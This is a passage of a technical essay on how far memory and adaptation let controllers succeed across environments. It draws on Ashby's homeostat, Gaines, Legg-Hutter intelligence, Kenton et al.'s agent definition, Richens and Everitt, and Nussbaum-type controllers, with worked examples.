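Under the rule −sign x, with b uniform between 0.6 and 2, a start closer to zero than 0.6 always succeeds. A start at a greater distance x succeeds if b exceeds x, which has probability (2 − x)/1.4. This probability falls to 0.9 at x = 0.74 and to 0.5 at x = 1.3. All the basins are symmetric about zero, so their half-widths are enough to describe them. The average half-width is 1.3, half the length of 2.6 found earlier.

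Now add the mirror-image gains, from −2 to −0.6, so that half of the motors have reversed wiring. The fixed rule fails on all of those from every start except 0, and its common basin shrinks to that single point. Its average is still 0.65. The one-bit controller, starting with its bit at +1, does better on every measure:

| Half-width of | −sign x, gains 0.6 to 2 | −sign x, both signs | One-bit controller, both signs |
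|---|---|---|---|
| Common basin | 0.6 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Probable basin, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Probable basin, p = 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.16 |
| Average basin | 1.3 | 0.65 | 1.18 |

The average of 0.65 hides complete failure on half of the family. Kosoy wants to describe a system that succeeds without knowing which environment it is in, so the common basin, or a probable basin at a high level, seems a better choice than the average.

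A different fault of the common basin is that the hardest member of the family limits its size. Including a single motor with a gain of 0.1 would cut the common basin of −sign x from 0.6 to 0.1, although no controller could do better with a motor that weak. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) adopts the same worst-case standard for decision problems with partly hidden states. It assumes that the true model is one of a known set, and looks for a policy that does as well as possible on the worst of them. The policy is then guaranteed to do at least that well on the true model, but the guarantee is nearly worthless if the set includes a model on which every policy does badly.

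A common remedy is to measure *regret*, the shortfall from what the best policy for each environment would achieve. With gain b, the widest possible basin has half-width |b|. The rule −sign x attains this for every positive gain, so a weak motor no longer worsens its score. With reversed wiring, its regret is |b|, which reaches 2 in the worst case, compared with about 0.38 for the one-bit controller.

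This choice can affect what a trained system learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) studies policies that behave in deployment as if they pursued a proxy for the intended goal. It proves that such policies can arise when training approximately maximizes the average value over environments, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, training on randomly drawn environments produced such policies, and current methods based on regret were more robust. The reason may be visible in the one-number system. If only 1% of motors have reversed wiring, the average basin of −sign x has a half-width of 1.287, against 1.3 without them, so a designer who looks at the average has almost no reason to change the rule, even though its largest regret is still 2.

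### Gaines's three modes of adaptation

Brian Gaines had already defined adaptation over a set of tasks in 1969, in *Adaptive Control Theory*. The controller whose bit could flip only once was *potentially adaptive* to both wirings, since it could come to perform well with either, but not *compatibly adaptive*, since adapting to one could leave it unable to adapt to the other. A controller is *adapted* to a task if, in its present condition, it would perform the task satisfactorily every time the task came up. It meets the stronger condition of being *jointly adaptive* to a set of tasks if it is compatibly adaptive to them and, in adapting to any one, eventually becomes adapted to all of them at once.

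The definitions of potentially adaptive and jointly adaptive controllers again differ in the order of their quantifiers. A potentially adaptive controller can end up in a different condition for each task, and Gaines remarks that even a shoe adapts itself to a foot in this sense. A jointly adaptive controller reaches a single condition that serves every task.

Suppose one task is to bring x from 0.3 to 0 within 0.5 units of time with b = 1, and a second task is to do the same with b = −1. The one-bit controller keeps its bit between runs but restarts its distance checks. It needs 0.36 units of time if it starts with the right bit and 0.67 if it starts with the wrong one. Each time the motor is reversed, it therefore fails the first run and succeeds on later runs until the next reversal. That makes it compatibly adaptive, but it can't be jointly adaptive, because neither starting value of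 the bit lets it finish both tasks in time. The rule −sign x is not even potentially adaptive to the pair.

If the time limit is 1 instead of 0.5, the one-bit controller performs both tasks satisfactorily from the beginning, whichever bit it has stored. It then counts as jointly adaptive, even though it shows no adaptation when judged only by success or failure. Gaines describes such a case as "just a very good, but static, controller". A definition over a class of environments therefore captures how broadly a controller succeeds, whether or not that success comes from learning. For example, the rule −sign x learns nothing but has a sizeable common basin for gains between 0.6 and 2. Kosoy's formula needs a class that no static policy can handle.

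### Weighting environments by simplicity

The most ambitious restatement removes the need to pick a class by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They make this precise with the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment whose description needs ten more bits than another's counts about a thousandth as much.

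Legg and Hutter must weight environments unequally because probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite list of them. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should favour the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. An agent that follows this principle should do well on average under their measure.

Deep Blue scores very low because the rules of chess take many bits to describe and it does badly in environments other than chess. Legg and Hutter argue that a very simple learner would score higher. It keeps a table of the actions it has taken after each observation and the rewards that followed, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit regularities in a great many environments.

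Υ is an average over a class of environments, and it would be an average basin with simplicity weights if V were the share of starting states from which a policy reaches its target. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the policies with the highest Υ are exactly those that do best in the mixture of all the environments. Since the mixture can be treated as one big environment, the restatement and the larger state are equivalent here, and both require a choice of weights.

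### Does the choice of class decide the verdict?

Critics object that one can make almost any policy look good by choosing the class and the weights. A class can easily be too narrow. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) allows the environments in a class to differ as much as rival laws of physics do, but warns against classes that are too easy, such as mazes without loops. There are infinitely many such mazes, and a program that only follows the left-hand wall solves them all.

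Including every computable environment doesn't solve the problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Which environments count as simple also depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer whose program lengths K measures. Changing the machine changes each K by at most a constant, but because K appears in the exponent of an environment's weight, that constant can change the weight by a large factor.

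Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can distort scores without limit. For any computable policy, such as one that does nothing, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. A suitable reference machine gives this environment nearly all of the weight, so the chosen policy scores within any desired margin of the maximum. The measure is still legitimate because every environment keeps some positive weight. A similar construction brings the score of AIXI, the ideal agent that maximizes Legg and Hutter's measure on its own reference machine, close to zero.

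In the one-number system, let q be the weight on reversed gains. The average half-width is 1.3(1 − q) for −sign x and 1.3q for sign x, so which rule is better depends only on q.

One reply is that anyone making a claim should openly declare the class of environments it covers. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter's formula also works for a more restricted set of environments, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) studies measures with any nonnegative weights, of which Legg and Hutter's is one case. Gaines's requirement that people first agree on a point of view also covers the choice of tasks. An engineer who promises that a governor will work for loads up to ten tonnes is making a clear, testable claim, even though no theory of governors implies that limit.

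Some comparisons also need no weights. The one-bit controller has the same basin as the fixed rule −sign x for every positive gain and a larger basin for every negative gain, so its average is larger for every q above zero. Economists and decision theorists would say it *dominates* the fixed rule over this family.

However, dominance only helps when the class of environments is restricted. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates another over all computable environments, because each policy has environments that reward it and punish its rivals. For the fixed rule −sign x, one such environment is a motor that starts with b = −1, switches to b = 1 after 0.15 units of time, and burns out if it ever receives a positive command while x is positive. Under the fixed rule, x drifts from 0.1 to 0.28 and then returns to zero. The one-bit controller, starting from the same point, flips its bit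 at the first check, sends a positive command and burns out the motor. Nobody would design a controller with such a motor in mind, but excluding it is a judgement about which environments are worth considering.

Kosoy has proposed a measure that penalizes contrived weights. It takes the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the one under test, then subtracts the length of a program for the goal and a penalty for weights that depart from the standard simplicity weights. The penalty cancels any gain from building a particular policy into the weights. Changing the reference machine shifts the result by at most a constant number of bits, which is tolerable for a complex agent but could exceed the score of a controller with one bit of memory.

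Another approach measures how a policy's success grows as the environment gets larger. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* considers a sequence of ever larger environments, each containing the last, and adds up a policy's probability of success over all starts and goals. A finite lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score in any one environment, but as the environments grow it runs out of entries and falls back on a default action. In the long run, its score therefore grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. This removes the advantage of memorizing a particular class, but someone still has to choose the sequence. If the default action succeeds in most of what gets added, the lookup table does as well as a policy that recognizes patterns.

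## The view that adaptation marks a different kind of system

The size of a common or average basin measures how much a controller can cope with, but not how. One system may succeed in many environments because its single way of responding happens to suit them all, while another may do so by replacing a way of responding that has stopped working. On a third view, these are different kinds of system even if their basins are the same size.

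### Ashby's two feedback loops

In the classic statement of this view, *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system that works like a machine can produce behaviour that improves with experience. One of his examples is a student using a compound microscope, who has to push the slide further to the right to bring an object on the right into the centre. Beginners are clumsy at this, so they can't have been born with a mechanism for the reversed relation, but they manage it after a few days.

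Ashby's answer was *ultrastability*. The book's second edition, from 1960, describes two feedback loops, in a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*. In the fast loop, the organism and its environment continually act on each other. When a kitten near a fire moves, the move changes how warm it gets, and the warmth affects its next move. The slower loop runs through the *essential variables*, quantities such as body temperature that an animal must keep within limits to survive. This loop acts only when one of them crosses a limit. Some of the parameters that determine how the kitten reacts then jump to new values, and the fast loop continues under a new rule. The parameters jump again each time a variable crosses a limit, and stop once a rule keeps the variables within their limits.

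The process doesn't need any information about which values would work. Ashby saw the same pattern in Herbert Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When grains of carmine drift into it, *Stentor* at first goes on feeding. Then it bends away, briefly reverses the water current that carries the grains, and finally contracts into its tube. About half a minute later it comes out. If the grains are still there, it contracts at once, so the same stimulus now produces a different response.

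In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal. Ashby requires the parameters to jump well before the variables reach fatal values. Suppose the one-bit controller in the one-number system starts with the wrong bit for a gain of size 1, and flips its bit whenever |x| rises to a set limit. With the limit at 0.8 it recovers, because after the flip its push of 1 exceeds the drift of 0.8. With the limit at 1.2 the same flip comes too late, because the drift already exceeds the push.

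### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the idea. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned from the centre. The currents moved the magnets, which changed the currents. The strength and polarity of the connections determined whether the magnets settled in the middle or swung away.

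A 25-position rotary switch in each unit set some of these connections, using values Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. Four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a unit's magnet turned about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch moved to the next position. The switch kept moving until the magnet came back.

In one experiment, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet ran away, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. After a second reversal, the first three settings failed and the fourth was stable. Ashby also joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The machine became unstable, then found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. Removing the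 fibre made it unstable again. In Gaines's terms, the machine had adapted to the new task and was no longer adapted to the old one.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If both are properly connected to the ailerons, they do the same thing. If the ailerons are connected in reverse, the automatic pilot increases every roll and never stops doing so. A homeostat would also increase the roll, but only until the growing roll set its switches moving. Ashby concluded that its stability was "of an order higher" than the automatic pilot's.

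Ultrastability also simplifies design. By Ashby's count, a designer must adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly to make a linear system of a thousand variables stable, but needs to specify only about six things for an ultrastable system of the same size. The drawback is that the system takes time to find a stable setting. If half of the settings are stable, a random search needs two tries on average. If 20 connections must all have the right polarity at the same time, it needs about a million, and an aeroplane relying on the search would crash before it finished.

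### What Ashby said about the whole system

Some later writers held that ultrastable systems differ in kind from ordinary stable ones. In an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, Klaus Krippendorff describes the changes in an ultrastable system as qualitative because they happen in jumps rather than along a continuum. He also places ultrastability on a higher logical level than ordinary stability.

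The jumps are a weak basis for this view. Ashby argued in 1952 that they were necessary. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, some variable must have changed overnight and stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results would not have been regular. But *step mechanism*, an index page for Ashby's journal, lists later entries in which he questions whether step-mechanisms are necessary, including one headed "Ultrastability without step-mechanisms". The noise-cancelling headphones described earlier also adapt, though their settings change smoothly. The more durable part of Ashby's account is the arrangement of the loops, in which a slow process sets the rule that a fast process follows.

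Ashby held that whether this arrangement makes a new kind of system depends on which variables are described. A description of the homeostat that includes the switch positions has eight variables, four for the magnets and four for the switches. Those eight follow one fixed rule, as the variables of the automatic pilot do, and Ashby wrote that in this view the two systems "show no essential difference". A description of the magnets alone shows an obvious difference, because they follow one rule after another until they reach a stable one. Ashby used the same point to settle a dispute over whether a machine can be both determinate and capable of spontaneous change. He concluded that it can, because the machine is determinate when all its variables are taken together, while the variables an observer can see may change spontaneously.

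Ashby later sided more firmly with the larger state. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) denied that any machine changes its own organization, meaning the rule that takes its present state to its next one. As the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarizes the argument, a system whose rule seems to depend on its state really has a different rule that never changes. In a passage quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*, Ashby wrote that a machine can appear to organize itself only when it is coupled to a second machine, in which case one part reorganizes within an unchanging whole.

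Defenders of a difference in kind can accept all of this. Their claim is about how the whole divides into parts, which is easy to observe in the homeostat. A recording of all eight variables would show four moving constantly and four changing only when a magnet had gone too far. Nothing in the automatic pilot corresponds to the second four. Di Paolo distinguishes frequent small impulses to the variables from occasional lasting changes to the parameters. One can describe an ultrastable system as a single complex regulator that withstands both, or as a simple regulator that withstands the impulses and reorganizes itself after a lasting change. Di Paolo says that the system has learned only under the second description, and attributes the ambiguity to the different time scales.

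One of Di Paolo's own experiments, from 2000, shows why the second description is attractive. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to produce robots that moved towards light and kept the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. A neuron's connections could change only when its activity was too high or too low. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, which had never happened during their evolution. After the swap, a robot's neural activity went out of bounds, its connections began to change, and eventually it moved towards the light again.

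### Agents as systems that would adapt

Ashby's account depends on a particular mechanism, but a newer definition depends only on how a system would respond to a change. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

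Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The same calculation for other values gives:

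| p (goes where it meant to) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Changing either number reverses the best choice, and changing both restores it. If the mouse's choice follows these changes, the mouse is an agent by this definition.

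In Kenton and colleagues' models, each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on the others. The mechanism is p for the mouse's position, q for the cheese's position, and the mouse's decision rule for its choice. An *object-level intervention* sets a variable without changing any mechanism, as when somebody picks up the mouse on one trip and puts it in the left square. A *mechanism intervention* changes the rule, for instance by moving the cheese to the left on most trips from now on, so that the mouse can learn of the change. This distinction is close to the one between a knock to the state and a change in the dynamics, and only mechanism interventions test for an agent.

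The same tests can show what the mouse wants. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, a cheese-seeking mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label the decisions and goals in a system. They prove it correct under assumptions that include agents being perfectly optimal. Flint's definition has no such procedure, and Kenton and colleagues point out that it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent.

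They conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. However, the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They also consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy is "in general" not an agent, because it is frozen.

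### A frozen policy with a memory

That verdict suits a policy without memory. A policy with frozen weights and a memory is harder to classify, and Kenton and colleagues don't discuss one directly. But their appendix contains a useful precedent, a bandit algorithm, which is a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. They classify its second choice as an agent's decision because that choice depends on the result of the first, even though the program's code stays the same.

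A very simple mouse shows what is at stake. It repeats its last choice if it found the cheese and switches if it didn't. This is a fixed table with four entries, one for each combination of last choice and result. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, it stays on the right 70% of the time and returns from the left 70% of the time, so it goes right on 70% of its trips. If the cheese moves to q = 0.1, it goes left on 70% of them. It finds the cheese 58% of the time in either case. If somebody makes its choice irrelevant to where it ends up, it divides its trips evenly however the cheese is placed. A mouse with one remembered choice and one remembered result therefore passes the tests for a decision aimed at cheese, although it is too crude to meet the proof's assumption of optimality. (A mouse with the opposite table passes as well, as an agent that avoids cheese.)

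If a modeller treats the mouse's memory of the last trip as something it observes, the mouse no longer counts as an agent, because its decision rule is then the four-entry table, which stays the same wherever the cheese is. The same reasoning applies to a recurrent network with frozen weights.

One reason to count the mouse's memory as part of the mechanism behind its choice, and not as something it observes, is that the memory can help only by carrying information about the dynamics, p and q. The mouse starts each trip from the middle, and the cheese is placed at random each time, so if the mouse knew p and q, it would learn nothing more about the next trip from the last one. A policy that works out its speed from two successive positions is different, because speed affects what happens next even when the dynamics are fully known. This gives a criterion for a difference in kind: a controller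 adapts if it uses its memory in a way that would be pointless to a controller that already knew the dynamics and the present state.

Someone who defends using the larger state will reply that p and q are part of the state, so the mouse's memory is another estimate of something it can't see. The criterion does depend on first separating what varies within a trip from what stays the same between trips. But it still distinguishes two uses of memory that both fit the description "depends on past observations".

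### Success across shifts and causal models

A further argument starts from a proof by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A *causal model* here is a graph of which variables influence which, with the probabilities attached. The shifts are changes to individual variables, such as fixing a value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of such changes.

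The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a drug without examining the patients. The drug does 1 unit of good to a patient who has a certain disease and 1 unit of harm to a patient who doesn't, so the doctor should give it when the probability of disease is above one half. The natural rate of the disease is 20%. If a shift gives the disease to a randomly chosen fraction m of the patients, the probability of disease becomes m + 0.2(1 − m), which reaches one half at m = 0.375. Somebody who doesn't know the natural rate, but sees a perfect doctor start to give the drug at m = 0.375, can calculate that it is 20%.

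Decisions can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose a shift also gives every patient a fever. If the fever is a symptom of the disease, the doctor's switching point stays at 0.375. If fever causes the disease and raises its rate to 40%, the switching point falls to about 0.17.

Richens and Everitt show that, given optimal policies for all the shifts, this procedure recovers the full graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's success, in almost all decision problems of the type they consider. If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. In the example, a doctor allowed a regret of 0.1 could switch anywhere from m = 0.31 to m = 0.44, so someone working back from the switch would estimate the natural rate at between 11% and 27%. Richens and Everitt also ran the method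 on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how its errors depended on the agent's regret. They prove the converse as well, that a good enough causal model lets one find low-regret policies.

The agent in this theorem is told which shift has occurred, through an input to its policy alongside its ordinary observations, so the theorem does not show that the agent detects a shift. Richens and Everitt chose this setting because it is easier than adapting to unknown shifts. An agent that does well without being told would do equally well if it were told and ignored the information, so it too must have the causal model. Ashby's second loop was meant to solve the separate problem of how the agent would find out about the shift.

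The theorem supports a difference in kind less strongly than the paper's title suggests. A fixed table with one entry for each shift meets the theorem's conditions if the entries are good enough, even though the table never learns anything after it is made. The theorem establishes that success over a wide class of environments requires a corresponding amount of knowledge, whatever its source. The model also improves smoothly as the regret falls, which looks more like a difference of degree. The theorem covers only decisions that don't influence the environment variables on which success depends, so it leaves out the governor, the thermostat and most robots. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to them.

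Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise version of Conant and Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem*, which people often cite for the claim that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. They read the original theorem as showing only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function can be trivial.

### Where the system ends and how long one watches

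The thermostat and the frozen policy each fail Kenton and colleagues' test alone, but pass when considered together with whatever made them. The researchers accept this, and consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In one of their examples, a model includes a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. The blueprint is the decision in that model, but if the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Like Zadeh and Abel and colleagues, they conclude that how a system is classified depends on the frame.

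For the question of robust convergence, though, it is usually more useful to consider the system without the process that created it. If someone has just installed a thermostat with a miswired heater, it doesn't help them that its designers would have done better. The creation process can respond only if it is still running and receives information about the fault. When a manufacturer retrains a robot every night on the day's failures, the robot and manufacturer together do adapt, over days.

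Time scales matter within a single controller too. Suppose the cheese changes sides after a fixed number of trips. On the first trip after a change, the mouse that repeats successful choices still favours the old side and finds the cheese only 42% of the time. On every later trip until the next change, its success rate is 58%. Its average is 56% if the cheese moves every ten trips, but 50% if it moves every two, which is no better than always going right. If the cheese moves on every trip, the average is 42%, below chance. The mouse's memory is useful only when the dynamics last longer than it takes to respond to them. The closing summary of *Design for a Brain*, quoted from the 1960 edition on the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, gives a similar condition for learning organisms, which have the advantage when the disturbances change from one generation to the next but stay constant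 within each.

An observer can also watch for too short a time. While the cheese stays put, the mouse goes right 70% of the time, each choice independent of the last, so nobody who recorded only its choices could distinguish it from a memoryless mouse that tosses a biased coin. The observer could tell them apart only after somebody moved the cheese, although the two mice already differed in how they would respond to the move.

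Once an observer has settled the boundary and the time scale, the test gives a yes or a no, as a difference in kind requires. But a system can pass while hardly adapting at all. A mouse might consult its memory on one trip in a hundred and go right on all the others. When the cheese changes sides, its share of trips to the right falls from 99.7% to 99.3%. The mouse has adapted its policy, but it will miss the cheese almost as often as a mouse that can't adapt.

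## What memory lets a controller do that a fixed reaction cannot

The mouse that consults its memory on one trip in a hundred shows that adaptation comes in degrees. There may still be a difference in kind between policies with and without memory. A proof could establish this by showing that a policy with a little memory can do something that no memoryless policy can. Control theory and learning theory both contain such proofs, but they rule out different classes of memoryless policies.

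### A constant load

In the system dx/dt = u + d, d is a constant load of unknown size, such as a weight hanging from a winch, and the action u can be any number. The target is x = 0. Under the fixed law u = −2x, the system comes to rest where −2x + d = 0, at x = d/2. A stiffer law, u = −20x, reduces the error to d/20 but does not remove it.

Now give the controller one stored number z, which adds up the error over time:

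u = −2x − z, dz/dt = x.

The system can rest only where dz/dt is zero, which means x = 0 and z = d. It converges to that point because differentiating the equation for x gives x″ + 2x′ + x = 0, and every solution of that equation decays to zero. If x and z both start at zero, then x(t) = d·t·e^(−t), so the load pushes x out to about 0.37d at time 1, and x then returns toward zero. With this method, which engineers call integral action, z approaches d even though the controller is never given the value of d.

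No continuous memoryless law can do the same for even two different loads. Such a law always applies the same action u(0) at x = 0, so x can rest there only if d = −u(0). The relay u = −K sign x, which switches abruptly at zero, drives x back to zero against any load smaller than K, so a memoryless law can match integral action if the load has a known limit. But no memoryless law handles every load. From a start x₀ above zero, a load larger than −u(x₀) makes x rise whenever it is at x₀, so x can never get below that point.

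It seems fair to say that the integrator adapts to the load and to nothing else. Exposure to the load changes the controller's response to x = 0 from no push to a push of −d. The controller also passes the test suggested by the mouse, since a controller designed for a known d could use u = −2x − d and would not need z. But with the motor reversed, the integrator drives x away from zero, just as the fixed law does. Integral action is standard in industry, yet engineers rarely call it adaptive. Brian Gaines's point about classes of policies explains why, since engineers already count such controllers as ordinary policies.

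The *internal model principle* determines how much memory a task like this requires. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) quotes Murray Wonham's statement that a regulator that keeps working when the system changes slightly must use feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics behind the outside signals. A constant load d obeys dd/dt = 0, and z obeys the same equation whenever x is zero, so z serves as the copy. A load that varies as a sine wave of known frequency requires two stored numbers.

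What the controller stores also matters. Instead of an integral of the error, it can store the strength of its reaction, k, and raise it for as long as there is an error, with u = −kx and dk/dt = x². This looks more like adaptation than the integrator does, because the controller reacts more and more strongly to the same error. Berger and colleagues apply it to dx/dt = u + d with a load d that gradually approaches 3. From x = 1 and k = 0, the solution is x = (1 + t)^(−1/3) and k = 3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1). The error goes to zero slowly, and the gain k grows without limit. At time 999 the error is still 0.1 and the gain has reached 27, whereas the integrator only has to store the number 3.

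### A motor of unknown sign

In the one-number system dx/dt = x + bu, with b equal to 1 or −1, no memoryless law can bring x from 0.3 to zero under both signs, as shown earlier. The same holds for every start except zero. At a start x₀ above zero, the two rates of change have a positive sum whatever the law u(x):

(x₀ + u(x₀)) + (x₀ − u(x₀)) = 2x₀.

So in at least one environment, x rises whenever it is at x₀ and never falls below it. The same argument with signs reversed applies to negative starts. The common basin of any memoryless law therefore contains at most the point 0.

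The proof assumes that the law is *time-invariant*, meaning that its response to a given x never changes. It doesn't assume that the law is continuous or that the push is limited to 1. Choosing the push at random doesn't help much, because very rapid random pushes average out to a single effective value of u(x), and the same sum applies.

One stored bit is enough to escape this result. Suppose the one-bit controller pushes at full strength for a time T before it first checks its guess. If the guess is wrong, a start x₀ above zero moves to (1 + x₀)e^T − 1. The controller can still recover if this is less than 1, which requires

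x₀ < 2e^(−T) − 1.

With T = 0.1, this gives the limit of 0.81 found earlier. With T = 0.5 the limit falls to 0.21, and once T reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), the common basin is no larger than that of a memoryless law. Memory makes success possible here, but the basin shrinks as the controller takes longer to use it.

A gentler test would do better. Suppose the controller learns nothing about how x responds until time T. Its pushes before then are the same whatever the sign of b, and they shift x by equal amounts in opposite directions around x₀e^T, where x would have gone without any push. In one of the two environments, x is then at least x₀e^T, so no controller can guarantee recovery unless x₀ is below e^(−T). A tiny test push comes as close to this limit as one likes:

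| Time T before the sign is known | Common basin with a full-strength guess | Limit with a tiny test push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | within 0.81 of zero | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | within 0.21 of zero | 0.61 |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | only the point 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | only the point 0 | 0.37 |

A gentler test usually makes T longer, because a noisy sensor takes longer to detect the effect of a smaller push. Dual control deals with this trade-off.

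*Adaptive Control Theory* uses a related distinction to compare a reversed servo with a human operator. An *open-loop adaptive* controller identifies something about its situation and applies the policy that is supposed to suit it. A *closed-loop adaptive* controller measures how well its present and past policies have worked and uses the results to choose the next one. Only the human recovers, in less than half a second, because the human is closed-loop adaptive and the servo is open-loop adaptive. If x drifts at the rate assumed here and the unit of time is one second, a half-second delay leaves the operator a common basin of 0.21 with full-strength pushes. Gaines recommends combining the two kinds, since the open-loop kind handles expected changes quickly and the closed-loop kind can detect when its policy is failing.

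### Nussbaum's refutation of Morse's conjecture

The one-bit controller switches abruptly, and it needs to know that the drift is weak enough for its push. In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse considered a harder problem, the family

dx/dt = ax + bu,

where a is any number, b is any number except zero, the controller knows neither, and the action has no limit. Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller stabilizes every member of this family. In the same year the mathematician Roger Nussbaum refuted the conjecture by constructing one. Berger and colleagues give a short proof for a controller of Nussbaum's type with one stored number k:

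u = N(k)·x, dk/dt = x², where N(k) = k² cos k.

The stored number rises whenever x is not zero. As it rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values whose size grows without limit, so the controller pushes in each direction in turn with increasing strength.

To prove that this works, start with the rate of change of x²:

d(x²)/dt = 2x(ax + bN(k)x) = 2(a + bN(k))·dk/dt.

Both sides can now be integrated. If x₀ and k₀ are the initial values, then

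x² = x₀² + 2a(k − k₀) + 2b·(the integral of N from k₀ to k).

Suppose k grows without limit, and divide the equation by k − k₀. The left side can't be negative. On the right, the first term shrinks towards zero, the second is the constant 2a, and the third is 2b times the average of N between k₀ and k. For N(k) = k² cos k, this average behaves like k sin k, so it takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The right side must therefore become negative at some k, whatever the sign of b. This is impossible, so k must stay bounded.

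So k stays bounded, and because it never falls, it settles at some limit. While k is bounded, x grows at most exponentially, so it can't become infinite in a finite time. The equation also makes x² a continuous function of k, so x² settles at a limit too. If that limit were above zero, k would grow without bound, so the limit must be zero.

With one stored number, the controller has the whole line as its common basin for every a and every nonzero b. A time-invariant memoryless law has a common basin of at most one point even for the two systems with a = 1 and b = 1 or −1, by the argument about the sum of the rates.

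However, x can grow large before it converges. For a = 1, with x starting at 0.3 and k at 0, the equation for x² gives the whole trajectory. When b = 1, the controller first pushes the wrong way, and x reaches 2.1 before it returns to zero. When b = −1, the controller starts in the right direction but pushes too weakly, then pushes much harder in the wrong direction, and x reaches 7.1. The stored number k ends near 2.7 in the first case and near 6.1 in the second. If pushes were limited to 1, neither run could have recovered, and such controllers are also fragile under disturbances.

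### Laws that read only a clock

The proof about unknown signs does not apply to a law that depends on time, even if the law stores nothing that has happened. Consider starts within 0.4 of zero in the one-number system, with pushes limited to 1. For the first 0.26 units of time, the law pushes towards zero. If b = 1, every start above zero has by then reached zero or come down to 0.22 or less. If b = −1, every such start is now between 0.3 and 0.82. The position at that time is therefore enough to determine the sign. The law then places a threshold at x = 0.26, pushes towards zero below it and away from zero above it, and moves the threshold down to zero at the speed at which x falls under a correct push. Both groups fall to zero without crossing the threshold. Treating negative starts as the mirror image gives a common basin that extends 0.4 either side of zero.

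In this law the position of x replaces the stored bit, because it still depends on how the motor responded earlier. That information is lost when x reaches zero. Once the threshold has also reached zero, the law pushes outward from every nonzero position. This is correct for b = −1, but if b = 1, a small perturbation makes x diverge, whereas the one-bit controller would recover. The clock-reading law therefore reaches the target from a range of starting positions under both signs of b, but it doesn't meet the requirement in Flint's definition that it continue to do so despite perturbations.

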